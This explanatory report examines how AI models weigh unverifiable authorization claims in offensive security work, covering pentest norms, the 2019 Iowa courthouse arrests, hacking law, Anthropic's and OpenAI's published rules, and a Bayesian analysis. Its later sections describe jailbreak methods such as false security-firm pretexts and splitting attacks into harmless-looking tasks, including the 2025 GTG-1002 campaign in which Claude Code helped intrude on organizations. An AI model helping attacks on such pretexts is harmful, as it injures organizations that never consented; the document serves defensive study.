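# Authorization claims and offensive security agents: how AI models decide who may attack what

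## Security testing, permission and what a model can see

An offensive security agent is an AI model with tools that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems over many steps. Security firms use such agents to test their clients' defenses, and criminals use them to break in. Both give similar instructions, and the agent runs similar commands. A test differs from a crime because the target's owner has agreed to it, but the model usually has only the user's word for that. An authorization claim is a user's statement, made without proof, that they have permission. Models have helped intruders who lied about having permission and have also refused defenders who did have it.

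### Attacks that the owner wants

A penetration test is an attack on a system, carried out with its owner's agreement, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *CHECK penetration testing*, defines it as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". Typically a client hires a firm, and the two agree on a scope, which lists the systems and accounts the firm may attack and the techniques it may use. The firm then carries out the attack and writes up what it found.

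Red teams test more broadly. They imitate a real attacker from start to finish to learn whether anyone notices, so they test staff and procedures as well as technology, the Washington news station WTOP (2026) explained. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such exercises. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one that a critical infrastructure organization requested. In another, the red team carried out a long simulation of a state-backed attack on a federal civilian agency without giving notice (CISA, 2024). Such an exercise is much less useful if the people monitoring the network know it is coming.

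In a bug bounty, a system's owner invites anyone, including strangers, to look for flaws under published rules, and pays those who follow the rules and report one. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a similar invitation, usually without payment. In CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, the owner promises anyone who makes a good faith effort to follow the policy that "we will consider your research to be authorized". Both kinds of invitation have limits. The US registry for .gov domains lists in its *Vulnerability disclosure policy* which systems researchers may test and which methods they may not use. In recent guidance, several national cyber agencies ask suppliers to forbid copying data, planting malware and disrupting services, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*.

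In capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), players attack systems built as targets and prove success by finding a hidden string of text, the flag. Permission rarely comes up because the organizer owns all the systems involved. CTFs are also a common way to measure how well AI agents hack, as Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) note in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*. It is therefore ordinary for a user to tell an agent that its target is an exercise, which makes the claim useful as a pretext, a false account of the setting or of the user's permission.

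A security test follows the same technical steps as a crime because it would be worthless otherwise. Tester and thief both map the machines they can reach, work out what software runs on them, find a flaw and get in. Both then look for wider privileges and a path to the systems that matter. The tester stops after showing that the attack works and reports it, while the thief takes the data. The difference therefore appears late in the sequence, and agents don't see some of it, such as the report and the meeting with the client.

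Some attackers even use the same software as security testers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reported an NCSC warning that organizations in several sectors had suffered incidents caused by attackers using agent frameworks "originally designed for red teaming". The NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks climb since September 2026. It added that the attacks all targeted familiar weaknesses, and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. The frameworks added speed, persistence and low cost.

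### What the agents can do

The best current evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published on December 1, 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practicing attacks. It took five months to design, build and secure, and unlike the institute's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 runs without human help. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

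Those runs somewhat overstate the model's ability. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These models also still fail at some tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber tests on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none at the top level, "Elite". But a few hundred dollars is a small sum, and a reasonably well-kept network is no longer safe from everyone who lacks the skill to attack it themselves, so a good deal now depends on whether the model agrees to help.

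### Three questions

Arguments over whether a model should have helped with an attack tend to conflate three questions: who is asking, whether the target's owner has agreed, and whether that agreement covers the particular action.

A user's identity doesn't establish what they have permission to attack. A well-known security researcher has no right to attack a bank that never invited her, while an anonymous teenager has permission to test a company's systems if he follows its bug bounty rules. The company may not need his name until he reports something. Permission can also run out partway through a job. Suppose a retailer hires a firm to test its online shop, and the firm's agent finds a password that also opens a server at the retailer's payment processor. The firm is genuine and the retailer agreed to the test, but the retailer can't give permission on behalf of another company. An agent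 that had treated the matter as settled once it decided its user was legitimate would continue onto that server. Identity can be checked once per customer, but the question of scope arises with every command, which means many times in a fifteen-hour run.

### What reaches the model

A model has few ways to learn any of this. It reads the conversation, including any files the user adds, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the business that built a product around the model. Its tools return what the target sends back. The developer may also hold account data, such as a verified name, a payment record or past warnings, but the model sees this data only if the developer passes it on.

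The only evidence of identity in the conversation itself is what users say about themselves. A system prompt may state that every user is a vetted employee, but the model cannot observe the vetting. Account data is better evidence, but it describes the account holder, who may not be the person typing. Martin's report mentions illegal resellers of model access among the attackers' suppliers, and when someone gets access through a reseller, the developer's records describe the reseller.

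The owner's agreement is the hardest of the three to establish. Jones and colleagues write that "AI agents cannot reliably verify legitimate authorization". If a user pastes in a signed letter, the model can check that it names the right company and dates, but a forger can get those right too. The model can also look at the target's certificates and page content, which often show who runs a server. These can give the model evidence against the user's story, but they don't show what the owner has agreed to.

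An address alone is weak evidence of permission. Jones and colleagues found that models commonly rely on it, refusing to attack a well-known public site but agreeing to attack an address on the user's own machine. However, an address that looks local can lead to someone else's live server, and a famous domain name can lead to a private test copy. An agent also can't infer permission from a lack of resistance, or infer from resistance that nobody gave permission, since defenders in a no-notice red team exercise have good reason to treat the testers as criminals.

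Published policies are the partial exception, because an agent with a browser can read the owner's agreement on the open web without relying on the user's word.

How much is a bare claim worth, then? In terms of odds, a model should multiply its prior odds that the user is honest by the ratio of two frequencies: how often honest users make the claim, and how often attackers do. Typing the sentence costs nothing. Attackers who know that it helps will nearly always type it, while plenty of honest testers never think to mention their contract. The ratio then sits near one, or even below it, and the claim should barely move the model at all. Details that an outsider would struggle to invent, or that the model can check against the target, do better. (Developers' written rules for models give such claims varying weight.)

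Scope is the part of authorization that a model can check most independently, provided someone has given it the terms. If it has a list of permitted systems, it can compare each planned action against the list and stop when a target, such as the payment processor's server, isn't on it. This works well when the user is honest and the agent might stray, but it doesn't prevent a dishonest user from listing systems they have no permission to attack.

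### Where a request can be stopped

Developers do not leave all of this to the model's judgment. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published just before it released GPT-6 Astra, describes the company's arrangements fairly fully, and they are a reasonable guide to the layers in use.

The innermost layer is the model's trained refusal, which the developer produces by rewarding the model for declining certain requests. OpenAI tested this layer with a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it was trained to refuse. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests in that set, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This layer alone would still let through about one in twelve.

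Safeguard classifiers are separate models that read the requests sent to a model, or its answers, and block those that look like misuse. OpenAI also runs classifiers on activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, so these classifiers don't rely only on the wording. An attacker can evade a classifier that sees one message at a time by splitting a large job into small requests that each look harmless. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations, and it also searches for abuse after it has happened.

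Account-level settings change what the other layers permit for a given customer. OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and it reserves the most advanced security work for selected testers and members of an access program. These settings reflect who is asking, but provide little evidence of whether the owner of a particular target has agreed to the test.

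The remaining layer is the agent's surroundings, which include the addresses it can reach, the tools it can run, and the systems that monitor it. If a firewall lets an agent connect to only three machines, the agent cannot attack a fourth, whatever it believes about its permission. No other layer restricts the agent regardless of what it believes. However, customers who run agents on their own computers set these limits themselves. OpenAI describes isolation and network controls for its own training systems. For customers, it describes monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and stop activity that looks unauthorized.

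Open-weight models, whose parameters are public, lack much of this protection. Anyone with the hardware can run one without the developer's classifiers or account checks. That leaves the model's training to refuse, which further training can weaken.

### The two errors

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, give an everyday example of a dual-use request, one that defenders and attackers both have reason to make in much the same words. A user asks a model to scan a private codebase for the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious web application flaws. The user might be a developer at the company the day before a release, or a thief who has copied the code and is looking for a way in. Helping the thief and refusing the developer are both errors, and if the two send the same sentence with nothing else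 to distinguish them, no rule about the sentence can avoid both. Under a stricter rule, the model would help fewer thieves but refuse more developers, and only more information about permission can reduce both errors together.

Helping an attacker and refusing a defender also do different amounts of harm. Linder and colleagues argue that a small share of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the harm, while the benefit to defenders adds up across many ordinary requests. If so, a developer could sensibly accept refusing a fair number of defenders to stop one capable intruder. OpenAI leaned that way with GPT-6 Astra. It expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that its checks might pause or stop legitimate work, including some not directly related to security.

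The argument is weaker than it looks for routine requests like the code scan. The NCSC already sees attackers using cheap, capable open models, so a refusal may delay the thief by only a few minutes, and it delays the developer about as long or longer. For work that only the strongest models can do, the thief has no alternative, so a strict rule is much more useful.

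## How human testers prove permission, and the Iowa courthouse arrests of 2019

Human penetration testers also look like criminals while they work, and whoever catches them has to decide whether to believe their story. Paperwork showing that they have permission is usually enough, but it wasn't in Iowa in 2019. The testers' documents were genuine and the police had confirmed their story, but a sheriff jailed them because he denied that their client could give permission for that building.

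### The documents

The client and the testing firm agree in the contract on the price and usually on who pays if something breaks. The rules of engagement set out how the test will run. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a template for them in Special Publication 800-115, its 2008 guide to security testing. The template has entries for the scope, people on both sides, schedule, test site, target systems, permitted techniques and handling of the client's data. It also covers what to do if a real incident happens during the test, and ends with a signature page. NIST defines the rules as giving the team authority to carry out the activities described in them "without the need for additional permissions".

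The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, written by a group of practitioners, covers similar topics but focuses more on ownership. It tells testers to confirm, before they attack, that the addresses on the client's list belong to the client. It also tells them to ask about outside companies whose equipment the test will involve, such as hosting providers, because those companies may need to consent too.

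Testers who enter buildings also carry an authorization letter, which they call a "get out of jail free" letter. It briefly summarizes the authorization for guards and police officers who haven't seen the contract, and it lists people at the client they can call. Since anyone can print a letter, most of its value lies in those calls. Even a call proves little unless the officer has reason to think the person answering works for the client and isn't an accomplice.

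System owners publish bug bounty policies, which often contain a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. An agency that uses CISA's template promises not to pursue or recommend legal action. If a third party sues the researcher, the agency promises only to make its authorization known. It can't promise much more because an owner can't waive someone else's claims.

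### The night in Adel

Iowa's judicial branch hired the Colorado security firm Coalfire in 2015 and again in 2019. The second contract was worth $75,000, according to Fairmont Sentinel's *Iowa* (2019), and covered physical tests at three named buildings, including the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel.

The two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, later sued the county and its sheriff. *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), filed in that case, is the most detailed account of the night. It gives one side of the story, so its judgments of the sheriff's character deserve some caution. Its timeline is more reliable because most of it comes from police cameras.

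The rules of engagement allowed "physical attacks", including lockpicking, and the courts had asked that nobody warn local police. Three court employees had signed the authorization letter. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) reports that the testers could impersonate staff and follow employees through doors, but could not force doors open or try to subvert alarms.

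Shortly after midnight on September 11, 2019, the two men found a courthouse door unlocked. They closed it, let it lock, and opened it again by slipping a piece of plastic through the crack. Then they set off the alarm, on purpose by their account, and waited for the police. At 12:41 they came downstairs with their hands raised and gave a deputy their driver's licenses and the letter. Wynn offered to show the officers the rules of engagement on his laptop, but none of them looked.

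A sergeant telephoned Andrew Shirley, one of the letter's three signers, who said it covered the situation. At 12:54 a deputy told the testers they could leave, but they stayed to chat because the deputies wanted to hear about the job and how to get into it.

Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived about two minutes later. He told the testers that "this isn't the Court's property, it's the County's property". Wynn answered that Iowa's courts had hired them and had given them this address. Within 45 seconds Leonard asked an officer to take the men into custody, and by 1:04 they were under arrest.

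Leonard didn't speak to anyone from the state until afterward. At 1:46 he called Shirley, who insisted that the testers were supposed to be there and pointed out that the courts had offices in the building. Leonard kept the testers in jail. Between seven and eight that morning, a court administrator he knew and trusted confirmed that the people named in the letter worked for the state.

KrebsOnSecurity, quoting an earlier Ars Technica article, gives a more complicated account of the calls. One person listed on the letter didn't answer, and another said he didn't believe the testers had permission for physical intrusions. Both accounts may be true, since the letter named three people. If so, the client's staff disagreed about what they had ordered.

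### Whose permission counted

Leonard's objection that night was only about the state's authority. In an email that OODA Loop quotes, he wrote that "the state had no authority to authorize a break-in of this building". Years later he testified that he had also doubted whether Shirley really worked for the state. DeMercurio and Wynn reply that he never raises this doubt in the footage, and the sergeant agreed under oath that Leonard's whole argument had been about the state's authority.

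The testers had good evidence that the courts had agreed to the test. The letter was real, the names on their licenses matched the contract, a signer vouched for them by telephone, and the courthouse was on the list of targets. But none of this showed that the courts were entitled to agree on the county's behalf, so more checks of the same kind, such as a call to another signer or a digital signature on the letter, would not have answered Leonard's objection.

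The county owned the building and had to provide the courts with space in it. Leonard conceded that this made the judicial branch a "rent-free tenant". A tenant can normally invite a guest in, but it is much less clear that a tenant can hire someone to get past the landlord's locks at midnight.

On the other hand, the courts did have power over security there. A judge chaired the courthouse security committee, and in 2008 another judge had issued a security order for the building and made the sheriff responsible for carrying it out. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court banned weapons from the public areas of courthouses across the state, citing its constitutional power to supervise the lower courts. If judges can give a sheriff orders about a building's security, they can arguably check how well that security works. Whether the courts could authorize the test was a fair question, and someone should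 have asked it beforehand.

Coalfire hadn't asked who owned the buildings. Its chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm had not known that the state owned some things and the county others. He said that when a chief security officer asks for a test of certain network addresses, the firm would typically "say okay that's enough", and that it was now wondering when a lawyer should review such requests. A security chief who lists a server that belongs to a subsidiary or a cloud provider can easily make the same innocent mistake as Iowa's court staff, who listed a county building.

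In most cases nobody contests the signer's authority, and the letter is enough to prove permission. Coalfire called the 2019 arrests the first time that a letter and calls from the client had not led to its employees' immediate release. By contrast, the testers recall in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that a state trooper who came across them in the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines during the same engagement verified their authorization and let them carry on. Hanson (2019) notes in *Iowa chief justice apologizes for courthouse break-ins* that the state owned that building.

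The paperwork was also unclear about scope, so an officer who read every page that night could still have been unsure whether the entry was allowed. One clause of the rules of engagement limited testing to between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Mountain time, while another allowed physical testing "during the day and evening". Leonard relied on the first clause, and the testers read "evening" as lasting until 6 a.m. Leonard also argued that opening a door with a tool amounted to forcing it, although the rules allowed lockpicking. After the arrests, the Fairmont Sentinel reported, the state said it had hired Coalfire only to test electronic access to court records, though the contract also provided for physical testing.

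### The charges and the lawsuit

The testers spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of third-degree burglary and possession of burglar's tools. A magistrate raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said in an affidavit that nobody had told her the courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass in October 2019 and dropped them on January 30, 2020.

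The courts meanwhile adopted a new policy. Raccoon Valley Radio reported that lawyers must now review every information security contract, the contract must state precisely what testers may do, and sheriffs must have a say in any infiltration test. These changes address both the disputed authority and the unclear scope. But the policy also bans after-hours entry and physical break-ins, so Iowa's courts gave up the kind of test that had shown how easily a stranger could get in.

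DeMercurio and Wynn sued for false arrest, malicious prosecution and defamation, among other claims. The county argued that the state court administrator had no authority to let anyone into a county-owned courthouse, according to Breached.Company's *A Chilling Precedent for Cybersecurity Professionals*. The two sides settled for $600,000 on January 21, 2026, as the testers' lawyer announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). Goodin's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* (2026) reports that the trial was days away.

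No court ruled on whether the state could authorize the test, although the testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized. The large payment suggests that the county was not confident of winning, but a jury could have sided with the testers without deciding whether the state had that authority. Burglary in Iowa requires an intent to commit a felony, an assault or a theft inside, which is hard to attribute to people who wait for the police with a letter. Breached.Company, a trade blog, reports that the county admitted no liability and that its current attorney, Matt Schultz, promised to prosecute if the situation arose again.

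### What the law means by authorization

Laws against hacking also depend on permission, and they are not always clear about who can give it. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. Congress defined exceeding authorized access but not authorization.

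The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, a test it described as "gates-up-or-down". Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his corrupt motive made no difference under this statute.

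In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies count too. This matters to testers because a scope is a set of contract terms. If a client lets a tester into a server but puts one folder out of scope without locking it, *Van Buren* doesn't settle whether opening that folder is a federal crime.

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or fix a security flaw. Researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to make systems or their users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if they call it research.

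The policy also covers mistaken permission. Prosecutors are not to charge access without authorization if someone with the authority to grant permission had granted it, or if the defendant didn't know the facts that made the access unauthorized. That would probably protect a tester whose client turned out not to own the server. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so it would not have stopped an Iowa county attorney from bringing charges, and it doesn't stop an owner from suing.

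British law is more explicit about whose consent counts. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access to the program or data and has no consent from anyone who is. A letter signed by someone without that entitlement is therefore not valid consent. It may still save the tester from conviction for the basic offense, because prosecutors must prove that the tester knew the access was unauthorized.

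The act originally had no defense for researchers who look for flaws uninvited and report them, and security companies campaigned for years to add one. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. Such a defense would mainly help people who have no client, while hired testers would still need consent from someone entitled to give it.

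## What developers tell models to do with claims they cannot check

A model usually can't call someone who signed the testers' letter, as the officers in Adel could, so its developer has to decide in advance how much the user's word should count. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that lean toward believing people but set some limits that apply whatever a person claims.

### Anthropic's constitution

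In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how Claude should behave and why. Fortune (2026) reported that the 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The new constitution gives Claude a method for judging requests from strangers.

Claude typically can't verify who it is talking to, so Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same setting, and to choose the response that would work out best across all of them. Claude's answer is then a policy. If it agrees to probe a server for one user, it is agreeing to do so for everyone who would word the request that way, including thieves.

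The best policy depends on the stakes. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to hurt others. It considers other tasks fine even if most users asking for them mean harm, because the harm is small or the benefit large. A user's stated reasons can shift the judgment either way. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks about maximum medication doses. Claude can give more latitude if it has good evidence, beyond the user's own claim, that the user is a doctor, but it should remember that people also pose as doctors to get around its rules.

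Anthropic also argues that if someone gives false context to get help, part of the responsibility for the harm shifts to that person, and that Claude has behaved reasonably if it acted on a sensible reading of what it knew. Claude is also not the only safeguard, since Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude have their own.

Claude has a few prohibitions that apply whatever the user's reasons. One covers cyber operations that clearly have a harmful offensive purpose and could cause substantial damage. A plausible story about a contract makes the purpose unclear, so an attacker who tells one can avoid the absolute rule and have Claude weigh the request like any other.

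### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a set of rules ranked by authority. Neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override the "root" rules at the top. The rules described below come from the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), which the company has since updated twice. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own limits. OpenAI lists no change to the rules below, but both updates also included minor edits that it didn't itemize.

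OpenAI made "Assume best intentions" a default in its first Model Spec, in 2024, and by October 2025 it was a root rule. If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should typically comply. It should never decide whether to refuse by asking users what they intend. OpenAI's example is a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-meter radius. The model should calculate it, unless the user says they want to build the bomb and need to know how much explosive to buy. Asking whether the user plans to build it violates the rule.

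The ban on asking about intent makes sense, because the question only helps if attackers answer it truthfully. Questions about permission can be more useful, because the answer may include something the model can check, such as the address of a bug bounty policy. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's rule also forbids questions about permission.

Under these rules, the model refuses a user who admits to bad intent, but a claim of good intent changes little because the model already assumes it. Criminals rarely announce their plans, but honest people claim to have criminal plans even less often, so it makes sense to treat an admission as strong evidence. Both companies relax their safeguards for vetted security customers, through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the Daybreak tiers listed in OpenAI's *Changelog*, but Anthropic still prohibits these customers from making any request with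 stated malicious intent.

OpenAI accepts that some users will get help by lying. Its models should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, so a thief can get the same answer by posing as a shopkeeper. OpenAI calls this "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and may act against the user's account. Its recommended answer names the methods without explaining how to carry them out, which limits what a thief can learn from it.

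Other OpenAI rules account for users who lie. Its models may not tailor political persuasion to a particular person, even when users describe themselves and ask to have their minds changed, because OpenAI reasons that anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI also forbids its models from giving detailed, actionable steps for illicit or harmful activities, even for a good cause. Read literally, this rule would prohibit much ordinary penetration testing, which OpenAI plainly permits. More detailed policies must therefore set part of the boundary for security requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that its public document may not include every detail.

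OpenAI lists hacking among the high-risk activities that are off limits to agents unless their instructions explicitly authorize it. Here, "authorize" means only that the user, or the business running the agent, has told it to hack something. The rule should stop an agent from breaking into a system on its own initiative because that looked like the quickest way to finish a task. It doesn't protect the owner of a server that the user has told the agent to attack. For that, OpenAI relies on its separate rule against helping with illicit behavior, which is again hard to apply when the user's intent is unclear.

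By default, OpenAI's models treat the text of attached files as information, not instructions, so they can consider a pasted authorization letter as evidence but don't have to follow any commands in it. OpenAI also tells agents to act as if their actions have real consequences, even in what seems to be a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. This is a sensible defense against an agent wrongly concluding on its own that a real company is an exercise. It is much weaker against a user who falsely says the target is an exercise, because that claim can serve as the explicit instruction that lifts the rule.

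### What customers agree to

Usage policies apply to customers rather than models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in a system "without authorization of the system owner". It permits legal security work if users own or operate the system, the owner has authorized the work, or the work falls within an authorized bug bounty program or disclosure policy. It also makes users responsible for what their agents do.

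Unlike OpenAI's rule for agents, Anthropic's policy depends on the owner's consent, but it doesn't explain how to establish who the owner is. The Iowa testers could have read it carefully and still entered the courthouse in good faith.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies forbids customers to use its services to breach or damage someone else's systems. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI bans content that facilitates phishing, malware or the disruption of other people's services. Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

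Customers who lie about their permission to attack a system break these policies, but the developer learns of it afterward, if at all.

### From text to behavior

For a model to follow a published rule, its developer has to train it on examples that reflect the rule. During training, Claude critiques and revises its own responses against the constitution, as Fortune describes, and Anthropic then trains the model toward the revised versions. Claude also uses the constitution to write synthetic training examples, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. These could include the same hacking request with and without a claim of permission, each paired with the response Anthropic wants.

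OpenAI uses a technique called deliberative alignment, in which it teaches a model the text of its safety policies and trains the model to reason about the relevant ones before answering. During training, a second model with access to the policies grades the answers, and OpenAI rewards the first model for good grades.

Neither method guarantees that the model will follow the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind changes to the text, can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it, and can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new setting. This seems a particular risk with authorization claims. If users who mention a contract nearly always get help in the training examples, the model may learn to help whenever it sees the word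 "authorized".

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of test scenarios that OpenAI now uses to check for gaps between its Model Spec and how its models behave. These gaps can be large. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec told models not to be. A model that agrees with its users too readily will probably also believe them too readily.

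Developers can build safeguard classifiers from written policies. Staff list what to allow and what to block, a model writes many examples of each, and the developer trains the classifier to tell them apart. Anthropic described this method in 2025 for blocking questions about chemical weapons.

A classifier can't verify the owner's consent either, so it can't directly apply a rule against hacking "without authorization." Its developer has to choose criteria visible in the text, such as the technique or the target, and the classifier will block some legitimate work as a result. Anthropic tells customers that a block doesn't by itself mean they have violated its policy. An advantage of classifiers is that developers can train them to ignore claims of permission, which makes them harder to get past with such claims than the models they protect.

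### How far a claim should move the model

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

Suppose 10,000 people ask an agent to look for weaknesses in a web server and try to get in, and 2% of them, or 200, are attackers. Suppose also that 40% of the honest users say they have authorization, while only 20% of the attackers think to say so. The agent then hears the claim from 3,920 honest users and 40 attackers. Attackers make up 40 of those 3,960 people, or about 1%. Written as a formula:

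P(attacker | claim) = (0.20 × 0.02) / (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 0.01

The claim has halved the risk, from 2% to 1%, because honest users make it twice as often as attackers do.

The table keeps everything else the same and raises only the attackers' rate, as would happen once they learned that the claim works.

| Share of attackers who claim authorization | Attackers among users who claim it | Attackers among users who don't |
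|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 40% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

If attackers and legitimate users claim permission at equal rates, the claim is not evidence either way. If 95% of attackers claim it, and a smaller share of legitimate users do, the claim is a mild warning sign, and users who never mention permission are less likely to be attackers.

Training a model to distrust people who claim permission wouldn't help for long, because attackers would stop claiming it. They can adapt to whatever wording gets them help, while most honest users don't know that the wording matters. An attacker who is refused can also add a contract and try again, so the outcome depends on the best wording they find. If a model rewards bare claims of permission, those claims should therefore gradually lose nearly all their value as evidence.

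By contrast, if honest users were a hundred times as likely as attackers to supply some proof, the risk among those who supplied it would fall from 2% to about 0.02%.

### The same risk, two different answers

As well as considering the probability that a user is an attacker, the model has to weigh the harm one attacker could do with its help against the benefit to one honest user. If 2% of users are attackers, there are 49 honest users for each attacker, so helping is worthwhile as long as the harm is less than 49 times the benefit.

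This example compares two requests, again using invented numbers and assuming that 2% of the users making each request are attackers. In the first, the user wants help understanding the results of a vulnerability scan. Helping has a benefit of 1 if the user is honest and a harm of 5 if the user is an attacker. Over 100 requests, helping does 98 units of good and 10 of harm, so the model should help. In the second, the user wants the agent to take control of a hospital's live network. An honest test of that kind is valuable, so the benefit is 20, but the harm from a real attack is 10,000. Over 100 requests, helping does 1,960 units of good and 20,000 of harm, so the model should refuse.

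Even at its most informative, the authorization claim doesn't change the answer for the scan results or the hospital network. Halving the risk to 1% raises the break-even point from 49 times the benefit to 98 times, so the claim matters only for tasks between those two figures. The scan results are well below that range, and the hospital network, at 500 times, is well above it.

Anthropic's thresholds fit the same calculation. Refusing a task because one sender in a million might misuse it makes sense if the harm is about a million times the benefit to an ordinary user. Few security tasks have so much more potential for harm than benefit, though an attack on a power grid might.

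In practice a model can't measure harm and benefit this precisely, and the share of attackers varies by task. It is probably higher among people who ask for help taking over a hospital network than among people who ask for help reading a report, which strengthens the case for refusing the hospital request.

### Does blaming the liar help?

The best argument for giving claims some weight is that most people who make them are honest. In the example above, 98% have a good reason for asking, and a model that treated them all as suspects would be close to useless for security work. Professionals in other fields also act on what clients tell them, and people don't usually blame a locksmith who took reasonable care and was deceived.

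A lie also leaves a record. A user who invented a client and a contract can't plead a misunderstanding as easily as one who asked a vague question. The record gives the developer clearer grounds to ban the account, and it would help prosecutors under Britain's Computer Misuse Act because it is evidence that the user knew permission was necessary.

But all of this happens after the attack, and a ban doesn't return a hospital's stolen records. The attacker loses nothing by making the claim. The hospital never agreed to rely on the user's honesty, and it gains little from knowing that the liar deserves most of the blame. An agent that can take over a network in less than a day may finish before anyone reviews the conversation.

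Bans are a weak deterrent. Anthropic forbids banned users to return through another account, but it has to recognize them first, which is harder if they use a reseller or a stolen account. They can also switch to another provider. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. Losing one account therefore might not stop them. Anthropic may also have few records to consult in some cases, because it exempts some organizations from its usual data retention.

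The argument about responsibility correctly explains who is at fault, and it is a good reason not to condemn a model that a careful liar has fooled. But it is a poor guide to whether the model should help, because the expected harm is the same whoever is to blame. This hardly matters for minor tasks, which the model should usually help with even if the user makes no claim. For a live attack on someone else's systems, an unsupported claim should have almost no effect on the model's decision. Some researchers would go further and have models disregard the stated purpose entirely.

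## Intrusions carried out under false claims of authorization, 2025 to 2026

Attackers have falsely told AI models that they had permission to attack real organizations, and the models then helped them. The pretexts in the three best-documented cases were work for a security firm, a bug bounty and a capture-the-flag exercise. In at least two of these cases the attackers also had other ways of getting past refusals, which makes it harder to tell how much the lies contributed.

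### The supposed security firm

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to spy on organizations in several countries. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

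The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also split up the work. A person entered a target into software the group had built, and the software gave Claude one task at a time, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the whole attack, so Claude could do its part without seeing the rest.

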